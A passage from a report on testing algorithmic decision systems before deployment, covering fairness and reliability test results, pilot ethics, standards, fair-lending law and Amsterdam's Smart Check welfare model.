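| Heart disease, 1989 | 303 | 0.867 | 7.8%, inconclusive | 0.118, inconclusive | 34.4%, fail |
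| Diabetes in 130 hospitals, 1999–2008 | 99,492 | 0.636 | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| NHIS 2023, diabetes | 27,114 | 0.839 | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
| NHIS 2024, heart disease | 9,747 | 0.836 | 1.1%, pass | 0.328, fail | 22.5%, fail |
| NHANES 2021–2023, diabetes | 4,096 | 0.964 | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |
| BRFSS 2024, heart disease | 44,888 | 0.767 | 3.6%, pass | 0.233, fail | 64.2%, fail |

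All the models were fast enough. The 2024 BRFSS survey had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, two of the best predictors of heart disease, so a model built on the earlier questions could not run unchanged, which is a common problem in practice. On the invented patients, two other types of model had almost the same AUC as the main one, so overall accuracy would not have distinguished the three, but both passed the reliability check that the main model failed.

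The researchers then ran the same tests on one credit dataset and two income datasets. All three models passed on reliability but failed on sensitivity. One income model had an AUC of 0.89 but an impact ratio of 0.12 for race, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

The sensitivity failures look worse than they are. Lowering a threshold only adds flags and raising it only removes them, so the flip rate is just the size of the change in the selection rate. If the welfare system flags 30% of claims at a threshold of 0.5 and 42% at 0.4, the flip rate is 12%. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 should change who gets flagged. A well-calibrated model that gives many patients a 30% risk will fail the sensitivity test, while an overconfident one that pushes every score close to 0 or 1 could pass.

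No model passed the sensitivity test on any of the ten datasets, so the test does little to distinguish good models from bad ones. A secondary check is whether more than 15% of patients have scores within 0.05 of the threshold, and the models passed it on all six real health datasets. A welfare office would learn more by testing the thresholds it might use.

The inclusivity measure also has a weakness, because it takes the widest gap among many groups, and small groups produce wide gaps by chance. In the NHIS 2024 test data, one racial group had about 14 people and another about 26. Leaving out both groups reduced the gap from 0.328 to 0.221, which still clearly fails the test.

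Bellibatlu and colleagues list eleven limitations. The most serious is that nobody has tried RISED with a hospital team before a real release, so it is unknown whether a model that fails will harm patients. The default limits come from convention. Most of the real data come from surveys rather than hospital records, and the hospital diabetes dataset counts visits instead of patients, which makes its intervals too narrow. The reliability result depends on which changes the tester tries, and this study used random noise to simulate real differences in record-keeping. The package handles only yes-or-no outcomes, and the researchers did not try it on neural networks. It also can't test for information that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient looks sicker than expected from the numbers.

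They recommend rerunning all the tests after any repair, because closing the gap for one group sometimes widens it for another. They place RISED before the shadow run, which hospitals call a silent trial, and say that good results alone do not justify starting the shadow run.

### Including the reviewer and the procedure

So far the tests have covered only the software, but a caseworker usually decides what happens after a flag. Suppose the system wrongly flags 100 honest people in each of two equally large groups, and caseworkers then clear 70 in group A and 40 in group B. Investigators will visit 30 honest people in group A and 60 in group B, although a test of the software alone would have found no gap. Good reviewers could also remove a gap that the software created. But the doctors who reviewed the health-care algorithm's choices barely narrowed the gap, and an office shouldn't assume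 that its own staff will do better.

Testers can check whether caseworkers rely too much on the system's scores by using files whose correct answers are already known. Caseworkers judge some files with no score, some with a correct score and some with a deliberately wrong one. They should know that an exercise is under way but not which scores are wrong. If they make more mistakes with a wrong score than with none, they are relying on the scores too much. Majumdar and colleagues say a red team should examine overreliance, as well as how a system communicates uncertainty.

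Reviewers should also work at their normal pace, because a reviewer with ten files a day may catch errors that a reviewer with sixty would miss. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that trust, clear explanations, the number of alerts and the fit with existing work determine whether a sound medical model helps anybody. They cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases. Staff who get that many alerts for so little benefit may start ignoring them.

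The team should then trace the whole procedure for an invented claimant who has been wrongly flagged. It can read the letter she would receive, try to reach someone by phone, file an appeal, and count the days until her payments resume. If that takes eleven weeks, she may be unable to pay her rent, and lowering the software's error rate would not shorten her wait.

### The harm a test can do

Tests on old records can expose private information and distress the testers, but they don't change anybody's benefits. A pilot can. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, propose choosing the test with the highest expected value, which they define as:

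value = information gained − ethical harm − cost

All three terms in the formula are forecasts. Ethical harm is a weighted sum over values such as privacy, fairness and avoiding injury, and the team or its regulator sets the weights. Gupta and colleagues present the formula as a way to organise the decision and don't expect anyone to calculate an exact answer. Two pilots could have the same total harm even if one spreads it evenly and the other concentrates it on one group.

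Test results are useful only if they can change what the organisation does next. Suppose a pilot would wrongly flag 60 people whom the current method would have left alone, but has a 30% chance of exposing a fault that would cause 400 wrong flags after release. On average, the pilot prevents 120 wrong flags and causes 60. If the organisation has already decided to launch whatever the pilot finds, the pilot prevents none and still causes 60.

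The same arithmetic supports doing the shadow run first. Suppose a shadow run would catch the fault two times in three. After a clean shadow run, the chance that the fault is still there falls from 30% to 12.5%, so the pilot would prevent only 50 wrong flags on average while still causing 60. The office could then make the pilot smaller, or keep paying flagged claimants during it, which would hardly make the results less informative.

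Two of the cases that Gupta and colleagues discuss involve live tests that went wrong. Tesla's automated driving system was involved in fatal crashes during training and testing on public roads, and critics wanted stricter offline tests first. Microsoft tested its chatbot Tay offline, with user studies and stress tests, before putting it on Twitter in 2016. Users found a weakness that those tests had missed, and Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours. An office therefore can't rely on earlier tests to make a pilot safe. It should start the pilot with few people and decide in advance what would make it stop the pilot.

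Consent is more difficult. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users without telling them, to study how friends' emotions affect people. Many critics thought this was wrong. Others replied that this kind of objection reflects an "A/B illusion", in which people object to randomly assigning two policies even though they would accept either one for everybody. That reply is partly convincing for the welfare office, whose current method also leads to investigations of honest people and may never have been tested. But it applies only if neither option is known to be worse, and it doesn't justify secrecy.

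Asking for volunteers would be more respectful, but volunteers may differ from other claimants, which would make the results less informative. Claimants who depend on the office for their income may also feel unable to refuse. For tests on people who haven't consented, Gupta and colleagues recommend prior approval from an outside review board, as in medical research. Guidelines for medical trials sometimes allow a placebo when patients risk no more than temporary discomfort or delayed relief. By that standard, a pilot that made a few claimants answer extra questions might be acceptable, but one that stopped their rent money would not be.

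### What the ISO/IEC standards cover

The specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published in November 2025, provides part of an official procedure. It applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and makes risk the main basis for choosing tests. The team ranks possible problems by likelihood and severity, then addresses each with a test, a review of documents or, where testing can't help, something else, such as a contingency plan.

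The specification describes both risks and requirements as vital, so testers don't have to choose between them. This fits well with pairing ethical and functional tests. It also lists the oversight of decisions among the areas to search for risks, which gives an office a reason to include its caseworkers. It puts tests of the data and the model after tests of small pieces of code and before tests of the whole system, and calls for repeating the model tests periodically after release.

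Guidance on red-teaming itself is further off. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* (42119-7) is meant to explain how to plan, run and document a red-team assessment of any AI system, and how to fit it into the system's life cycle. It joined the work programme on 15 April 2025 and is still listed as an approved work item, meaning the standards bodies have agreed to produce it but have not published it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, on systems that generate text, is due to build on Part 7. For now, an office that hires a red team has to write its own definition of an adequate exercise into the contract.

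## Turning test results into a deployment decision

A red team's findings alone are not enough to decide whether to deploy a system. Suppose a caseworker testing the welfare office's system reports that it flagged a cleaner with three employers, although she had declared every hour. The office decides 200,000 claims a year, and nobody can tell from one case whether this is an isolated error or a reason to stop the project.

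### From one finding to a number of people

The test lead should start by reproducing the finding. She reruns the record on the frozen version, then asks a colleague to enter the same facts from scratch. If the flag doesn't return, the cause may have been a typing error, or the system may give different answers to the same input, which is itself a fault. If the flag does return, she changes one field at a time until she knows what triggers it. Here the trigger is a mismatch between payslips and tax record, which is common among people with three or more employers. The office can now count the claimants who fit this description.

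She then has the graders rate how badly a wrong flag would hurt one such person. They need to know what that person would lose, whether that person would find out why, and how long a correction would take. As in the test plan, they rate severity separately from the number of people affected.

Last year's records show that 2,000 of the 200,000 claims came from people with three or more employers. The office draws 200 of those claims at random, runs them through the system and investigates each flag. It finds 20 wrong flags, or 10%. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag 200 people a year, although with a sample this size the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 300. Those 200 errors are 0.1% of all decisions, too few to show up in an accuracy figure rounded to the nearest percent.

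Finally, the finding needs an owner, a named person who must fix it or explain by a set date why they haven't. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for organisers, including who will carry out the fix, how anyone will check that it worked, and who will be accountable if it didn't. An owner with no authority over the budget or the vendor can do little to get the problem fixed.

### What a clean result proves

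Many tests find nothing, and people tend to read too much into that. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent random cases all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small medical trials. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut, the rule of three, which sets the bound at 3/n. For 300 clean random cases, the formula and the shortcut both give the bound of about 1% mentioned earlier.

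For the welfare office, 1% is 2,000 people a year. A flaw that affects 0.1% of decisions would go undetected in a sample of 300 about three times in four, and the office would need roughly 3,000 cases with no failures to lower the bound to 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies within subgroups. If 60 of the 300 cases come from disabled claimants, the bound for them rises to about 5%.

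*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If graders recognise only half of the wrongful decisions they see, finding none in 300 cases supports an upper limit of 2% on the true rate, rather than 1%.

This arithmetic doesn't work for cases that a red team picked by hand. If the system passes 300 of those, the testers' suspicions were wrong 300 times. That is somewhat reassuring if the testers were good, but it doesn't put a bound on the failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) separates gaps in the evidence that more data can close from gaps that it can't. Hand-picking leaves the second kind, because even 3,000 such cases wouldn't support a bound.

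A drop in red-team failures can be mistaken for an improvement in the system. Suppose the red team gets 30 bad decisions in 100 attempts from one version and 12 in 100 from the next. The repair may have worked, but the testers may also have had less time or weaker ideas, or the graders may have been more lenient. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many claims about which AI system is safer rest on such mismatched comparisons. Their examples are attacks on chatbots, but decision systems have the same problem. To compare two versions, the office should run the same new cases on both and hide from the graders which version made each decision.

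### Release, restrict, repair or abandon

| Decision | When it makes sense | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The version meets every pass mark and no severe finding is open | Someone to watch the minor flaws that remain |
| Restricted release | The flaw affects cases that staff can recognise in advance | Another way to handle those cases, and a date for reviewing the restriction |
| Repair and retest | Developers know the cause and have a plausible fix | Both kinds of test on the new version |
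| Abandonment | The fault lies in the purpose or the data, or the permitted attempts have run out | A workable alternative and a contract that lets the organisation leave |

The office could restrict the system by sending every claim with three or more employers through its current method, and the software would still handle the other 198,000 claims. The office can apply this restriction because the number of employers is in the record. If the system instead mistreated people who had fled a violent partner, and their files didn't mention it, the office couldn't identify their claims and would have to choose another option.

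How well developers can fix a model depends on what they are allowed to know about its test results. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how US financial institutions test their models for discrimination. Many lenders keep data on race away from model developers, so that it can't influence the models. At some lenders, developers can't see the results of the discrimination tests either. One engineer described colleagues who learned only that they had to change their model, and then had to guess how. Red-teamers should tell developers what went wrong, even though they have good reasons to keep their test cases secret.

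Abandoning a system is rare, but Amsterdam did so with its welfare screening model. It is harder when a vendor controls the data. Ragnedda and Ruiu want procurement contracts to specify whether a public body can switch providers or shut a system down without losing essential data or services. Public bodies should check these terms before signing.

### Can better performance outweigh an ethical failure?

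Suppose the office's current method flags 900 honest claimants a year, 30 of whom have three or more employers. The new system would flag 600, including 200 with three or more employers, and would catch more fraud. A manager could fairly say that refusing to release it would put 300 more honest people through a needless investigation each year.

That is a serious argument because it weighs wrong flags against other wrong flags. Weighing recovered money against wrongful investigations is much weaker, since the claimants who are wrongly investigated don't get the money. But even under the stronger argument, one group gets nearly seven times as many wrong flags so that others get fewer. This trade-off can often be avoided. If the office sends claims from people with three or more employers through the current method, the total falls to 430, which is lower than under either alternative.

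Where no such option exists, the organisation can either apply a fixed limit or weigh each case. Some evidence on weighing comes from lending, and it is mostly discouraging. Lenders often have to decide how much predictive performance to give up for a model with smaller gaps between groups. Black and colleagues found that they nearly always decided this ad hoc, and that some modelling teams accepted no loss. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, the measure of how well a model ranks people, was meaningful. Another complained that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% over time before retraining it, yet refused smaller losses when the purpose was to reduce discrimination. If the people weighing each case are also responsible for performance, almost any functional gain will seem large enough to outweigh an ethical concern.

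Several participants wanted regulators to set an acceptable limit, but fixed limits have their own problems. Lenders mostly tested for gaps by race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, although the law also protects other groups. One institution considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group were no further apart than the historical ones. This rule is clear, but it allows any inequality already present in the historical rates. A fixed limit can also block a system that is better than the one it would replace.

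A reasonable compromise is to set fixed limits on the most severe harms, such as a wrong flag that stops a family's rent money, and weigh other harms against the system's benefits. The office would then never have to decide how many evictions to accept in exchange for a faster system. It could still accept a slightly longer questionnaire for some claimants in return for fewer investigations overall, provided it recorded its reasons.

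### Who can block a release

Raji and colleagues compare a decision system to a power plant that generates electricity reliably but pollutes its surroundings. Ordinary quality control would pass the plant, so they argue that checking ethical compliance needs a separate governance structure. They also want auditors to identify in advance who can act on the results, since audit findings are often ambiguous.

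A separate structure may still lack the power to stop a release. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, internal teams may never recommend blocking a release because of conflicts of interest, while external teams might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Lenders have the same problem after decades of practice. Every participant from a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated unit for monitoring compliance, but one engineer called fair lending "a legal advisor" whose advice the business side can ignore. An executive may decide that a fairer model isn't worth its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

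A public agency can give its testers more power than that. In the team described earlier, the test lead reports to the head of the agency. She could block any version that misses a pass mark or has an unresolved severe finding. Only the head could overrule her, in writing, and the agency would publish the reasons. The system would stay off if the deadline passed without a decision.

Someone with a veto may use it too often, because people will blame her for a harmful release but seldom for blocking a useful system. The head therefore needs the power to overrule her. Publishing a report each time the head does so is meant to keep it from becoming routine.

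### The charge of security theatre

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The paper reviewed six exercises, involving models from companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release. Only three published specific examples of what the testers found. It was often hard to tell whether the developers had sufficiently addressed the risks.

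The developers might reply that a test can be useful without stopping a launch. They proposed or made changes after these exercises, and according to the paper, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The sample also came from public reports and news stories, which are unlikely to cover a model that a company quietly shelved after a bad test.

Later evidence supports a narrower version of the criticism that red-teaming is theatre. If Chouldechova and colleagues are right about success rates, a developer can't show that a model has become safer just by reporting fewer successful attacks. A lawyer at one of the lenders also told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". An engineer or caseworker may find many faults without that pressure, but the organisation has little reason to act on them. The criticism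 therefore applies where nobody has to act on the results, and is much weaker where a system that misses the pass mark can't be released, as in Amsterdam.

### Tests that begin after the purpose is settled

Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an institution has chosen its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". No pass mark can remove this risk, which they call "bias laundering". A political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target, passes a compliance test and is presented to the public with an auditor's approval, even if nobody involved intends this.

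They propose that every audit of a consequential system answer four questions:

- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and what would happen without automation?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contract?
- Who benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected in time?

The answers can also change a functional result. An office may report that software has cut its costs when the software has only moved work to claimants, who now spend time on extra documents and appeals. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count this extra work as part of the system's performance.

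Some existing frameworks already cover a system's purpose. The risk framework of NIST, the US standards institute, calls for a decision on whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and UNESCO's impact assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified. Ragnedda and Ruiu acknowledge both, but argue that such frameworks are fragmented and sometimes voluntary, and that they often don't establish who has the authority to challenge a system's purpose.

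Ethical tests can expose a bad objective, as comparing a health-care algorithm's scores with patients' illness did in 2019. But a clean audit doesn't answer people who object to a system's purpose, such as critics of universities that spend scholarship money on wealthier students.

The criticism is largely correct about tests, and the remedy is to make a separate decision before testing. The welfare office should decide whether to predict fraud at all before it buys anything, and it should include claimants in that decision and consider other uses of the money. By the time the red team starts work, the office will have spent most of its budget, and few managers will want to hear that the project was a bad idea.

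### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as selecting job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits and judging creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in regulated products, including many medical devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the testing duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards for meeting those duties were late. Many guides still give the old start date of August 2026.

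The European Commission's *Article 9*, the consolidated text of the Act's rules on risk management, requires providers to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market or into service. They must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which amounts to a legal duty to set pass marks in advance. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and effects on children and other vulnerable groups. The risk that remains after any fixes must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't define acceptable risk or set the test thresholds. The Act thus combines fixed limits with a judgment about the remaining risk, and leaves much of both to the provider.

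The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It does not cover whether an office should be hunting for fraud at all. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, but Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

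If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore install a hiring tool in November 2027 and run it unchanged for years without meeting those rules, although discrimination laws would still apply. For high-risk systems used by public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

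The same amendment removes an obstacle to ethical testing. To compare error rates by ethnicity or disability, an office needs data that European privacy law normally restricts. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use these systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. They can use it before 2027.

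### Less discriminatory models in US lending

US lending law has gone further than the AI Act in one respect. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender could break the law unintentionally, through a neutral-looking practice that fell harder on a protected group. A legitimate business need was a defence, as in hiring. But *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that a plaintiff could answer that defence by pointing to an alternative that served the lender's goals equally well with less disparate impact. An accurate and useful model could therefore be unlawful because a fairer one was available.

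A fairer model is often available. Training involves random choices, such as which records the model learns from and in what order, so two models can be equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. One may approve far more applicants from a disadvantaged group than the other.

Lenders search for such models in different ways. Most participants in Black and colleagues' study reported removing one input at a time and retraining. A few described building thousands of candidates and choosing the fairest of those whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best.

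Critics have complained that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. Let c be the cost of training one more model and b the value the lender places on reducing the gap in approval rates by one percentage point. The lender can stop once the expected reduction from the next model is at most c/b percentage points. If another model costs $500 and a point is worth $50,000, the lender can stop when it expects a reduction of no more than 0.01 of a point. It can't know the expected reduction exactly, so it calculates an upper bound from the models trained so far, and it could show that bound to a court.

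On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. The lender still has to decide how much reducing unequal treatment is worth, because the rule doesn't determine that. The rule shows that repeating the same training procedure is unlikely to find a much better model, but a fairer one may still exist. For example, retraining the 2019 health-care algorithm a thousand times to predict costs would not have revealed the advantage of predicting illness. Hays and colleagues therefore present their method as one part of a wider search.

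It has never been clear how much more firms must be willing to pay for a fairer model. The US housing department stressed in 2020 that they need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that an alternative isn't ruled out simply because it costs somewhat more.

The legal basis for the search became much weaker in 2026. On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that supervises lenders, issued a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow claims based on disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the rule took effect on 21 July. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency no longer looks for disparate impact when it examines lenders or brings cases, and concentrates on direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

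The search still has some legal support. Lenders still may not deliberately use proxies for protected characteristics, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act, a separate law, covers mortgages. States such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Black and colleagues add that the rule changes the agency's position but doesn't settle what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the Act to cover disparate impact.

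Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington in May but didn't ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other lawsuit on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Consumer Finance Monitor expects the Washington case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the agency may well win there.

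Some lenders will probably search less for fairer models now that the CFPB's examiners no longer ask about disparate impact, even if the courts eventually restore the old rule. People interviewed by Black and colleagues said that regulators' examinations, far more than private lawsuits, made their firms search for fairer models and document the search. One lawyer added that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk.

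## Amsterdam's test of a welfare screening model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Slimme Check, or Smart Check, to select welfare applications for investigation. It ran the model in the background, then tried it on live applications, and finally dropped it. The case is unusually well documented because the city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and ran the journalists' tests on the city's data.

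Earlier failures in the Netherlands gave Amsterdam reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports found that a welfare fraud model was biased against women, parents and people who weren't native speakers of Dutch. According to its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam admitted that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have found the biases before using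 the model by examining the model's categories in light of Dutch welfare history.

### The model and its purpose

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and sends suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

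Smart Check was meant to take over the initial review from caseworkers. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and reduce bias below the level its caseworkers showed. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Welfare recipients have to repay any money they weren't entitled to, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's aim as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

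The model had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up separate contributions from its inputs so that staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigations department. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third made the decision on benefits.

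The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Each was labeled as "investigation-worthy" or not, which the city acknowledged was partly a matter of interpretation. The sample was also very different from the people the model would screen. More than half of the training cases were labeled investigation-worthy, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

### The citizens' council

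In late 2021 the project team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives who advised the city on welfare. The council was still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop the project.

The city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, summarises the council's reasons. The council considered it discriminatory to treat a person's age as a sign of risk. It objected to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The model was meant to detect mistakes as well as fraud, so 3% may understate what it could have found. But the city's own figures give a similar rate, since caseworkers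 flag about 7% of people and more than half of those investigations find nothing, which leaves only about 3% with a confirmed problem.

In response to the advice, the developers cut the number of inputs and removed some that could lead to discrimination, including age, but the project still went ahead. The council then stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have approved, because they were "very scared" of another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that they had distrusted the plan from the start. Other reviewers, including the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, had approved the project.

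### What the shadow run found

The city ran the trained model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% | 1.70 |
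| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% | 1.29 |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate. Someone defending the model could have quoted the last row and claimed that the model was, if anything, harder on Dutch applicants.

As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because, at least according to the reviewers, the model should flag a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the share of the group that did not need investigating, about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants.

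Those shares imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigating, which is close to the mix in the training data and far above 7%. The cases in the table therefore can't have been typical of the people who apply, unless the reviewers were much stricter than caseworkers usually are. The table is decent evidence that the model treated the two groups differently, but it doesn't reliably predict how many ordinary applicants the model would flag.

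The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag a man than a woman. The city measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions too, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so the burden should be the same for every group. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered it a measure of the model's efficiency that showed too little of the effect on vulnerable groups.

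The city's choice of the false positive share is defensible, and testers can calculate it by checking only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing which of the others were in order. But of the three measures on which non-Dutch applicants fared worse, the false positive share showed the smallest gap. Its denominator also includes people whose applications do have something wrong, although they can't be wrongly flagged. If the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to exactly 13.70%, the model would have met the city's definition of fairness, but a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would still have had good reason to complain, with a 34% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong.

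### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias remained. It used a technique called reweighting, which changes how much each old case counts in training:

1. Sort the training cases into four sets, by Western or non-Western nationality and by whether the case has the "investigation-worthy" label.
2. Give more weight to Western cases with the label and to non-Western cases without it.
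3. Give less weight to the other two sets.
4. Retrain the model, so that a mistake on a heavily weighted case costs it more than a mistake on a light one.
5. Repeat the bias tests.

In an invented example, 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases have the label. One way to choose the weights is to make the label equally common in both groups:

| | Western | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
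| Investigation-worthy | 40 × 1.25 = 50 | 60 × 0.83 = 50 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 × 0.83 = 50 | 40 × 1.25 = 50 |

After this adjustment, an input that only indicates a non-Western nationality no longer helps the model predict the label. The records stay the same, so any mistakes that investigators made remain in them.

The reweighting nearly equalized the false positive share, the city's chosen measure, between Western and non-Western applicants and between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Internal tests also suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, said the team could continue "because it was fair".

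But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as expected when the groups differ in how often they need investigating. Lighthouse also found that full-time parents, who already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, now had an even larger gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

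Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned officials that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall but still leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, where the bias would be hard to detect.

### The pilot

The city went ahead with a pilot in 2023. Members of the elected city council heard about it only in March, the month officials had planned to start. Openresearch.amsterdam dates the pilot from April to August, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

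The bias reversed, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse, investigations increased but were about as likely to find a real problem as under the old method. The model therefore missed both its functional and ethical targets.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's summary, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more wrong flags. The sources also disagree about whether a fair comparison was possible. Pulitzer Center describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model, whereas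 Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process, leaving the city with nothing to compare it with.

Lighthouse's version is better supported because it published its data and code, but its numbers also came from the city. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse saw no sign that anybody had adjusted the numbers, and the overall pattern held, but the exact percentages are not reliable enough to deserve much trust. Saving a copy of the data split would have prevented part of the problem.

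### Why the results changed

The rise in investigations has a likely explanation. Lighthouse points out that the pilot produced far more false positives relative to false negatives than before, which suggests that the threshold was too low. The training data made this almost inevitable. Suppose that half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, compared with 7% of live applications, and that the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, in the training data. For live applications, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07/0.93:

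1.27 × 0.075 ≈ 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%

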